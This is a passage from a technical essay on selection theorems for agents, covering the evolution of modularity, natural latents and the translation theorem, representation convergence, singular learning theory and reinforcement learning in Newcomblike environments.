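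The 2009 paper explains the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The evolving system is a matrix that turns a list of input numbers into a list of outputs. Its fitness falls with the squared error of the outputs and with a small penalty, ε times the sum of the squared matrix entries. Suppose the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). A modular matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) does this with a penalty of 2ε. A matrix with ½ in every position also does this, but it mixes the inputs completely and has a penalty of only ε, so selection under a fixed goal favours mixing.

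Now suppose the goal alternates between the original one and turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). The mixed matrix turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so only the modular matrix meets both goals. Evolution finds it quickly, but the modularity slowly decays if the goals stop changing.

Kashtan and colleagues prove this result for matrices of any size. They assume that the goals together contain enough examples to determine the matrix, and that some modular matrix meets all of them. The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If the goals were to turn (1, 1) into (2, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 2), the only matrix that met both would have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each output would depend on both inputs. Evolution would find that matrix just as quickly. Varying the goals selects for whatever structure solves them all, which is modular only if the goals share a modular solution. Random goals usually have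 no common solution, and switching between them produces a matrix that meets each one poorly.

An organism may also need to meet several goals at once. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes gene networks that must produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while keeping an old pattern in others, as cells in different organs do. Modules then prevent the two patterns from interfering. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* reports a similar simulation, in which selection for a second pattern raised the average modularity score from −0.2 to 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

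However, alternating targets don't always have this effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites whose targets kept alternating, but modularity did not increase under any settings of the original model. It also did not increase when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

Evidence from nature is also disputed. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, found that bacteria from more variable environments tend to have more modular metabolisms, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions this link.

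### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small modular neural networks without changing the goal. The networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to determine whether both halves contained a pattern from a given set. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. This second criterion affected selection only a quarter of the time, so that correct answers would matter more. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

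| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both halves" becomes "either half" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from extra runs that started with networks whose answers were all correct.

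Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly performing networks throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, were modular. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect as selecting for low connection cost.

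A penalty on the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results. Q also rose when the task was to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from all eight inputs, though it rose less than on the divisible task. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that a network's modules correspond to parts of its task. The rows about inputs and nodes are better evidence, and by those measures the penalty failed to produce the expected division in roughly half of the runs.

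Kashtan and colleagues' model also penalises connections, yet it favours the mixed matrix when the goal is fixed. It penalises the squared strength of connections, whereas Clune and colleagues' model penalises their number. Two connections of strength ½ incur half the squared-strength penalty of one connection of strength 1, so spreading a signal out reduces that penalty, but they incur twice the penalty on number. In the two-input example, the mixed matrix has 4 connections and the modular one has 2, although a matrix that copies the same input to both outputs also has 2. Weight decay, a common penalty in neural network training, penalises squared strengths, so we shouldn't expect it to produce modules as Clune and colleagues' penalty did.

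### Attempts with trained networks

The 2022 group met through AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and published its work on the forum LessWrong. It began by trying to replicate the neural network experiment in Kashtan and Alon's 2005 study, in which networks became modular on the eight-pixel task when the goal alternated between "both halves" and "either half". The group's networks were not modular whether the goal alternated or not, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The replication was not exact because the group used a simpler way of choosing parents. The group did not repeat the study's experiment on logic circuits.

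The group suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals might favour a non-modular network that handles that switch well. Modular networks should have the advantage when a change is new. A better test would therefore draw from a large set of goals with shared subtasks and never use the same goal twice. Another possibility was that the group's version of evolution couldn't find the modular solutions.

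One reader tried a version of this test with gradient descent. The reader trained networks on side-by-side pairs of handwritten digits to predict either their sum, x + y, or a weighted sum, ax + by, whose coefficients changed during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. If separate parts of the network handled the two digits, much of the activity would stay the same. The average change was 0.68 for the fixed task and 0.55 for the varying one, over about four runs each. This suggests that varying the task made the networks modestly more modular, but the reader was not satisfied with the measure, and training on the varying task sometimes failed.

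It is also unclear how modular ordinary trained networks are. Daniel Filian and other researchers reported clustering in modern image-recognition networks, but Filian says that repeating the experiments with another measure showed no more modularity than chance would produce. The 2022 group also found that, depending on how it converted a network's weights into a graph, one measure could show significant modularity where another showed none.

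### Whether broad optima are modular

Wentworth expected modules for a more general reason: he hoped that selection favours broad optima, meaning good designs that still work well after small changes to their parameters. If broad optima were usually modular, selection might produce modules even without varying goals or a penalty on connections.

His mathematical argument uses second derivatives. Suppose a network has two parameters, which differ from their best values by x and y. Near the optimum, its loss might rise by

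½(x² + 2cxy + y²)

where c measures how strongly the parameters interact. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has 1 in both diagonal positions and c in the other two, so its determinant is 1 − c². Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum. Since interaction makes the determinant smaller, he concluded that optima are broadest when their parameters interact little.

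This argument is backwards. The parameter values that raise the loss by less than T form an ellipse with area 2πT/√(1 − c²). The determinant, 1 − c², falls from 1 without interaction to 0.19 at c = 0.9, which makes the area 2.3 times larger. The ellipse is long and thin because raising one parameter while lowering the other hardly affects the loss. Lucius Bushnaq, who later joined the 2022 group, pointed out the problem in the comments. Wentworth conceded that he had plausibly made a sign error and that the argument might be exactly wrong, but the post still contains the argument.

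Wentworth also wondered whether he had kept the wrong quantities fixed, and the answer does depend on this choice.

| What stays fixed | Effect of interaction on the area |
|---|---|
| How fast the loss rises when one parameter changes alone | Larger |
| How far each parameter can move if the other adjusts to compensate | Smaller |
| The curvatures along the ellipse's long and short axes | None |

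The middle row uses the inverse of the Hessian, as a commenter suggested, and restores Wentworth's conclusion. But nothing in the argument justifies comparing optima that way. Breadth could also be measured by how much the loss rises on average after small, independent random changes to both parameters. The interaction term then averages to zero, so modularity makes no difference to breadth.

*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) explains where the interaction comes from. It shows that when a network fits its training data perfectly, each entry of the Hessian measures how much two features overlap across those data, where a feature is the effect of a small change in one parameter on the output. A large interaction therefore means that two features nearly duplicate each other. If they are identical, one parameter can rise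 while the other falls without changing the output.

On this account, optima are broad when networks have few independent features and those features are small. This is closer to simplicity than to modularity, since a network with two separate modules has no broader an optimum than a tangled network with the same independent features. A commenter objected that the post's worked example is unusually simple, because its output is linear in the parameters. Bushnaq replied that the derivation was only a suggestive hint. Interest in this measure of breadth has since faded, as *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* recounts. A comment there notes that the Hessian is degenerate in hierarchical models. Its determinant is then zero, so the formula for the area no longer works.

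Wentworth also argued from the number of parameters inside a module. Suppose a module has 100 parameters, and keeping its outward behaviour the same places only 3 conditions on them. There are then 97 independent ways to change the module without affecting anything else, and two such modules have 194. A commenter objected that the same reasoning applies to a network with no internal divisions. If it has 200 parameters and its final output places 3 conditions on them, it has 197 free directions. Requiring particular behaviour at a boundary inside the network only adds conditions. A member of the 2022 group agreed that the argument seems at first sight to show the opposite of what it should.

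Charlie Steiner doubted that breadth explains the modularity of animal bodies. Breadth would favour designs in which small mutations do little, but a small mutation can add a whole body segment, and this isn't necessarily harmful. He suggested that evolution favoured modules because they allow big, useful changes.

The conclusion may be true even though the arguments for it fail. In the 2022 group's early experiments on the eight-pixel task, modular solutions seemed broader than tangled ones.

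### What a general theorem would need

In 2021 Wentworth knew of no general selection theorem for modularity. Kashtan and colleagues' proof is the closest result here, but it covers only linear systems whose goals already share a modular solution. Clune and colleagues found networks that performed perfectly without being modular, so no theorem can derive modularity from performance on a fixed task alone. The experiments suggest two premises that could be added: a penalty on the number or length of connections, and goals that vary but share subgoals. The failed replications show that the second premise needs to be stated more exactly.

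Even then, the modules would match the parts of the task, which need not be a goal and a world model. A separate goal module would probably emerge only if the environment changed what the agent should achieve and left the rest of the task alone. The 2022 group suggested training an agent in a small two-dimensional world where the objective keeps changing but the navigation skills it requires stay the same. Navigation would correspond to the stable XOR modules in the logic circuits, and the objective to the part that evolution rewires. But the circuits had no input specifying the current goal. An agent that receives its objective as an input could handle every change without rewiring, so the argument for a separate goal module would not apply to it.

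## Abstractions that different selected systems share

Even if selection produced a network with a separate world model, someone reading that model would still need to know what its variables stand for. Two systems can make the same predictions with different variables, just as one map can give positions by latitude and longitude and another by distance and direction from a lighthouse. If selection in the same world leads different systems to the same variables, people have a better chance of recognising an AI system's concepts.

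Wentworth calls this expectation the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims, each of which could fail separately. The first is that a few numbers can summarize nearly everything about a thing that matters at a distance. The second is that many kinds of learner find the same summaries, and the third is that those summaries match the concepts people use. A rotating gear supports the first claim, because it contains an enormous number of atoms but only a few quantities, such as its speed and temperature, matter from across the room. The second would still be false if some learners tracked speed and others tracked an odd blend of speed and temperature. The third would be false if every AI system tracked a quantity that people cannot grasp.

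### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the variables they expect to be shared. A natural latent of a system with several parts meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means the parts are independent of one another given the latent's value. Redundancy means we can still work out the latent when any one part is missing.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. To an observer, many early heads make later heads more likely, but the flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. Any 999 of the flips usually determine the bias to within about three percentage points, and the missing flip would hardly change the estimate, so the bias also comes close to satisfying redundancy.

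Wentworth and Lorell's theorems use a stricter form of redundancy, in which each part alone determines the latent. A single coin flip gives little information about the coin's bias, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping the flips into two large halves and treating each half as one part. With two parts, the strict and looser conditions are the same.

The bias is still an imperfect example because no number of flips determines it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but the two halves then share information that the rounded figure omits, which weakens mediation. A coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time is a cleaner example, because the majority result in either half shows which kind of coin it is, with a negligible chance of error.

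Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two friends each vote yes half the time and agree in 90% of votes. All four combinations of votes occur, so any variable we could always work out from either vote alone must be constant, and a constant cannot explain why the friends agree. One observer might think that the second friend usually copies the first, another that the first usually copies the second, and a third that each follows the same newspaper about 95% of the time. These three models predict the votes equally well, but nobody can reliably compute one model's latent from another's.

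### Translating between two models

In Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and each contains a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

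1. If Alice's latent is natural, it equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂.
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so those two functions are independent too.
3. The two functions are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.

For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee then requires her latent to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

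With the 20% or 80% coin, Bob might track both the kind of coin and the year it was minted, or he might record all of the first 500 flips. Alice can work out the kind of coin from either. If Bob's latent is also natural, his latent and Alice's determine each other.

The theorem tolerates errors. Let H(Λ_A | Λ_B) be the average uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, for someone who knows Bob's. Then

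H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the two observables.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Unless the bias is near one half, the second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, so ε_red is only 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits. For the two friends' votes, the same bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost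 useless because a vote contains only one bit.

An earlier version of the theory allowed latents that the observables don't fully determine. Wentworth and Lorell say in the post introducing *Natural Latents* that this version gave much less satisfying guarantees. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that if two variables with finitely many values have an approximate latent of this looser kind, they also have one of the stricter kind whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. Later proofs reduced the factor to 96, which is still too large to be useful unless the original errors are tiny.

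### What a variable corresponds to

An agent's type signature should specify what the variables in its world model correspond to. The Gooder Regulator theorem leaves this partly open, because a memory that distinguishes the right cases can label them in any way. Nayebi's result that two agents share a memory up to relabelling likewise concerns only which histories they distinguish. If world models were made of natural latents, each variable would correspond to a feature of the world that can be estimated from separate parts of it, as the temperature of a gas can be estimated from separate regions. Wentworth expects theorems showing that evolved agents reason with such variables under a fairly broad range of conditions. These variables would also be natural inputs for an agent's goals.

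He similarly conjectures that agents appear in coarse descriptions of physics, in the sense that nearly all the information about some chunk of the world that reaches distant places would fit into a summary of the form (A → B) → A. For example, a chess player's neurons affect an opponent in another city only through the moves, and the opponent can predict many of those moves by assuming that the player chooses them for their consequences.

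The translation theorem does not cover the type signature (A → B) → A, because its latents are variables with definite values and the signature describes how an action would change if the model changed. Observers who had seen the player respond to only one position could agree on every observation so far but disagree about how the player's action would change.

### The objections of 2023

A long 2023 critique argued that the theorems in Wentworth's programme supported few of its main claims. Wentworth accepted much of the critique, and the 2025 paper answers part of it.

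One objection was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. An early result covered a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable can only decrease along the chain, so any that survives indefinitely must pass almost perfectly from each variable to the next. But useful abstractions often exist only at limited distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters across a room but not in another galaxy. The translation theorem answers this objection because it needs only two observables and has explicit error terms. It also answers the complaint that some of the central arguments were only proof sketches.

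The objection about the choice of variables still stands, because the 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its midpoint and separation, and the separation alone reveals nothing about the side. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into nearby regions. His critics answered that describing particles by their centre of mass is also reasonable.

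The theorem also does not address how a system encodes its latents. If Bob stored Alice's latent after applying a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, his latent would determine hers, but she could not feasibly compute hers from his. An engineer trying to read a network's concepts needs a translation that is feasible to compute.

The critique also faulted the programme for running few experiments. The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has between one and ten full-time researchers.

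### Evidence from trained networks

Most of the relevant experiments come from other researchers. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' internal representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One test used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in a vision model, then counted how many of those images' captions were also among the ten most similar to the original image's caption in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

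The result depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 13.5% with 1,024 pairs but 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

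Network size can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which improves by chance as the number of layers grows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by counting only similarity above what shuffled pairs produced. It also tested centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items at once. After the correction, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

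Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so a test on that collection requires finer agreement. They also found that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers, CKA still rose with language-model size, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Agreement about broad neighbourhoods is the best-supported result so far.

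Even that agreement need not come from selection. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a shared architecture can evidently produce high scores without any learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that making a stronger case would require examining how a system uses its representations in a task. For agents, the most relevant models are those that predict the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among them as largely unexplored.

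*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where two selection processes led to very different representations. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a small network that draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same image. The evolved network's parts corresponded to regularities in the picture, while the trained network split single regularities across several parts and mixed unrelated ones together. Drawing one image is a very narrow task. The case also does not contradict the translation theorem, because a network's whole internal state can determine a latent variable that no single part represents.

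### Whether selection produces natural latents

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, come closest to a theorem about training. They study networks whose trainable layers only multiply their input by matrices. One layer can double a feature and the next can halve it without affecting the output, so networks that fit the data equally well can differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network on random samples of data, also tends to find solutions where the gradients on individual examples are small. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this tendency selects the same representation, up to rotation and scale, in networks of different depths and widths.

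The result fails if training includes weight decay, or if each network has access to relevant features that the other does not. It also applies only to the minima of an approximation to the training process, and the proof does not show that training reaches them. The shared representation need not be a natural latent, because the proof does not use mediation or redundancy between parts of the data.

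Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that selected systems should tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observables are related, so a predictor with limited bandwidth should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every observable reveals, so a system that must work with missing inputs should tend to track it.

Their theorem does imply a modest selection result, however. Suppose a system sees X₁, keeps only an internal state M, and must then give probabilities for X₂. Its loss is −log₂ p when it gave probability p to what happened, which is the usual loss for language models up to a constant factor. If its average loss is δ bits above the best possible, M can leave out at most δ bits of what X₁ reveals about X₂. Putting M in place of Bob's latent gives, for any natural latent Λ,

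H(Λ | M) ≤ δ + 2ε_red

A predictor with low enough loss must therefore have a state that nearly determines the latent. With the 20% or 80% coin, a predictor that doesn't retain the coin's bias has one extra bit of loss over the next 500 flips, on top of about 361 bits that no predictor could avoid. As with the Gooder Regulator theorem, training might never correct so small a loss, and the result applies only if the system loses access to X₁. M could also encode the latent in a form that nobody can read.

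A direct test would start by finding the natural latents in some data. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proposes drawing a new value for every variable at once, each conditional on the original values of all the others. For 1,000 coin flips, the new sequence has roughly the same share of heads but keeps almost nothing else about the original. Researchers could then check whether networks trained on the data track the information that resampling preserves. The comparisons of vision and language models did not include this test, so their results do not show whether the features those models share are natural latents.

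## Approximation and robustness: what would make a theorem usable

Selected systems are near-optimal at best. They were selected on only a sample of environments, from a very small fraction of the possible designs. A theorem needs five properties to help predict what such a system contains.

1. Tolerance: a system that performs slightly below the best possible departs only slightly from the predicted structure.
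2. Checkability: someone can test the premises on a trained system.
3. Stability: the conclusion survives a modest change in the environment or in the variables that describe it.
4. Coverage: the theorem applies to the designs that selection is likely to find, not only to the best one.
5. Composition: other theorems can use the conclusion as a premise without errors growing out of control.

### A robot that is 1% below optimal

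Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day. Each morning it receives a message naming the right door, which is equally likely to be the front or the back. A sign at the building gives the same information, but it is missing on 2% of days. The robot scores 1 for choosing the right door and 0 otherwise.

An optimal robot always scores 1, so it must remember the message in case there is no sign. Another robot remembers nothing. It follows the sign on the 98% of days when there is one and otherwise goes to the front door, which is right half the time. Its average score is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. The theorem that every optimal policy remembers the message is true, but this robot has no memory and is only 1% below optimal. If the sign were missing once in a million days, the theorem would still hold, but a robot without memory would score only 0.00005% below optimal.

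A tolerant theorem must account for how often the memory matters, as Yamin and colleagues' bound on memory does. If the forgetful robot tosses a coin when there is no sign, it falls short by 1% whichever door is right, and the bound on the distance between its two memory distributions is 1 − 2 × 0.01/0.02 = 0. If a robot falls short by only 0.1%, the bound is 0.9, so its memory must nearly always distinguish the two messages.

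DragonGod, reviewing *Selection Theorems*, defends theorems about the limit of ever stronger optimisation by comparing them to a result about sorting. Any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. DragonGod also expects limits to be easier to analyse than intermediate stages of selection, and properties proved in the limit to become more reliable as systems improve. But the sorting result also gives a number for each n, such as at least 22 comparisons for ten items. The theorem about optimal robots gives no such number, so we can't use it to work out how good a robot must be before we can expect it to remember.

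### Testing premises and combining conclusions

Most of the recent theorems assume low regret, and measuring regret requires knowing the best possible score. We can find that score for a small simulated world but not for an AI system running a company.

Some premises are also harder to test than others. If an agent passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 0.3% of such tests. This supports a premise about average performance, like the one in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, but not a premise about every goal, because the agent might always fail at some goal that nobody tested.

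Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Richens and Everitt's procedure for recovering a causal model assumes unlimited queries that reveal the policy's exact action probabilities, whereas a real observer sees one sampled action at a time. How many such observations the procedure would need is an open problem, even for environments with two variables.

Wentworth's plan to combine many narrow theorems works only if their premises are compatible. Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers beliefs if the utility function is known, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem recovers a utility function if the probabilities are known. As Levine notes, behaviour alone can't determine both without further assumptions. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet. An observer could first learn the agent's utilities by offering it bets on coin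 tosses, where the odds are clear, but many trained systems have no way to accept such bets.

Errors also accumulate when theorems are chained. If three theorems each add an error of 0.01%, the total is 0.03%. But if each theorem turns an error of ε into one as large as √ε, an initial error of 0.01% can grow to 1%, then 10%, then 32%.

### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth expects the most important selection theorems to be about broad and robust optima. Broad optima tolerate small changes to a design's parameters, and robust optima tolerate changes to its environment.

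His argument for breadth is that natural selection and gradient descent move in small steps, so they can't reach a design, however good, if every nearby design performs badly. Breadth can also help a design persist. Suppose a narrow design leaves ten offspring and a broad one leaves nine, and a fifth of all offspring carry a mutation that kills the narrow design but doesn't affect the broad one. The narrow design then has eight surviving offspring and the broad one nine.

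This rules out isolated peaks, but it doesn't show that selection finds the broadest optimum. Selection can follow a narrow ridge to a narrow peak, even though most small changes at that peak are harmful.

The case for robustness is that selection uses finite samples of the environment. A design that exploits chance features of one sample will do worse on the next, so sampling noise favours designs that tolerate variation. But this applies only to variation that the samples contain. In the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, sampling more levels would never have penalised an agent for running right instead of seeking the coin.

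### Why varied environments might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues informally that varied environments favour systems that search for good actions at run time. Finding a good policy takes some number of bits of optimisation, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. The training process can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the system, or the system can do it when it faces a particular situation. Choices made in advance have to suit every situation, as in Wentworth's broader argument about the Gooder Regulator theorem.

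Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, and it costs f(x) bits to produce a system that can do x bits of search. Training divides what remains among the situations, so the optimisation applied to each is

(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this total largest. For example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 5x².

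| Number of situations | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | 1 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 1 |

The paper compares plants with animals. Evolution has to spread its tuning of a plant's behaviour over all the conditions the plant might meet, so the behaviour stays simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out what to do from what it currently perceives.

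The model's most important assumption is that tuning for one situation never helps in another. The left-hand-wall rule for mazes without loops is a counterexample, because training needs to find it only once. Varied environments therefore favour general methods, not only search. The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Other features of training can favour or discourage search. A preference for short programs favours it, because a general path-finding program can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. A limit on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Training also has to be able to reach a search procedure, and a half-built one may bring no benefit. Saving intermediate results helps by giving the system more time to compute, as when language models write out their reasoning before answering.

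Competition can supply variety even in a simple world. Edouard Harris, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested that after a few rounds of selection, most of the complexity an individual faces comes from its competitors. He noted that ordinary neural network training lacks this source of variety.

### Making breadth precise

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory can measure the breadth of an optimum even when the determinant of second derivatives is zero. It measures how quickly the volume of parameters with loss within T of the lowest loss shrinks as T approaches zero. If that volume is roughly proportional to T^λ for small T, then λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A smaller λ means a broader optimum.

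For example, if the loss for two parameters x and y is x² + y², the region where the loss is below T is a circle with area πT, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y can take any value from 0 to 1, the area is 2√T, so λ = ½. Dividing T by 100 divides the first area by 100 and the second by 10. Measuring x in different units multiplies the area by a constant but leaves λ unchanged.

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on n examples to give a posterior. For a region around an optimum with average loss L, define the free energy as

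F = n·L + λ·log n

leaving out smaller terms. The region's posterior probability is roughly proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F wins. The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only like log n. Simple, inaccurate solutions can therefore win when data are scarce and lose later.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. If the delivery robot's designs with and without memory are both local optima, the formula predicts which one is favored after a given number of deliveries. A theorem about exact optima can't make this kind of prediction. Suppose memory removes the 1% shortfall but raises λ by 5. The design without memory is then favored as long as 0.01n is less than 5 ln n, which is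 up to about 4,200 deliveries. If the sign is missing once in a million days, that design is favored for about 190 million deliveries.

When two designs fit equally well, the posterior's preference between them depends only on λ. If their λ values differ by 2, the posterior after 1,000 examples favours the simpler design, which has the lower λ, by about a million to one. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle internal model selection. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) connects a program's internal structure to its λ, so Bayesian learning can favour one structure over another even if both programs solve the problem perfectly. Predicting agents this way would require a proof that agent-like designs have low λ.

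### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian posterior assigns relative weights to all regions of parameter space, while gradient descent follows a single path through it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that there is little reason in advance to expect methods like gradient descent to favor the same solutions as Bayesian learning. It studies Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each downhill step, as a possible link between the two.

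*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stages of stochastic gradient descent as a fluid spreading through a porous material. It concludes that, with reasonable training settings, the process locally settles into a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which regions training can reach. Experiments on several models and datasets support this. But the result is local, so it doesn't tell us which region training will enter.

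Elliott and colleagues tested whether gradient descent moves from simple policies to complex ones, as the formula predicts for Bayesian learning. They trained a network to guide a simulated mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others. The policy went through three stages.

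1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. During the last stage, λ drifted down in every run although the policy hardly changed, so λ also depends on how the network implements a policy.

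This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning can go through similar stages, but it comes from one small environment. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between their posterior and gradient descent is still an open problem.

### A learner that cannot settle on the best policy

A theorem about a learning process needs no separate argument that selection reaches the designs it describes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves such a theorem for learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Linsefors mentioned the result in a comment on *Selection Theorems*, and Wentworth agreed that it was a selection theorem.

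Newcomblike environments respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, human drivers may cut in front of self-driving cars that they know are cautious. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one. The closed box contains a prize only if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box.

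In Bell and colleagues' version, the open box is worth 5. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty.

Average reward from the closed box alone = 10p

Average reward from both boxes = 10p + 5

Average reward of the whole policy = 5 + 5p

Always leaving the open box is the best policy and earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so the learner's estimates push it towards taking both. If it settles on that policy, it earns 5.

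Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, provided that their estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges. If a learner converged to a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually reveal the difference and it would stop taking that action.

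A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy, but the learner may never settle on one. In another example, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in whichever of two cities the agent is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, never chooses the cities with equal probability, so its policy can't converge.

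In Newcomb's problem, the effect grows gradually with the closed box's prize. If the prize were below 5 instead of 10, taking both boxes would be the best policy. If it were 6, a learner that takes both would earn 5 instead of 6, and its relative loss would grow as the prize rose further. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend on the policy only partly, so the losses may often be small. But if they are large, theorems that assume low regret don't apply.

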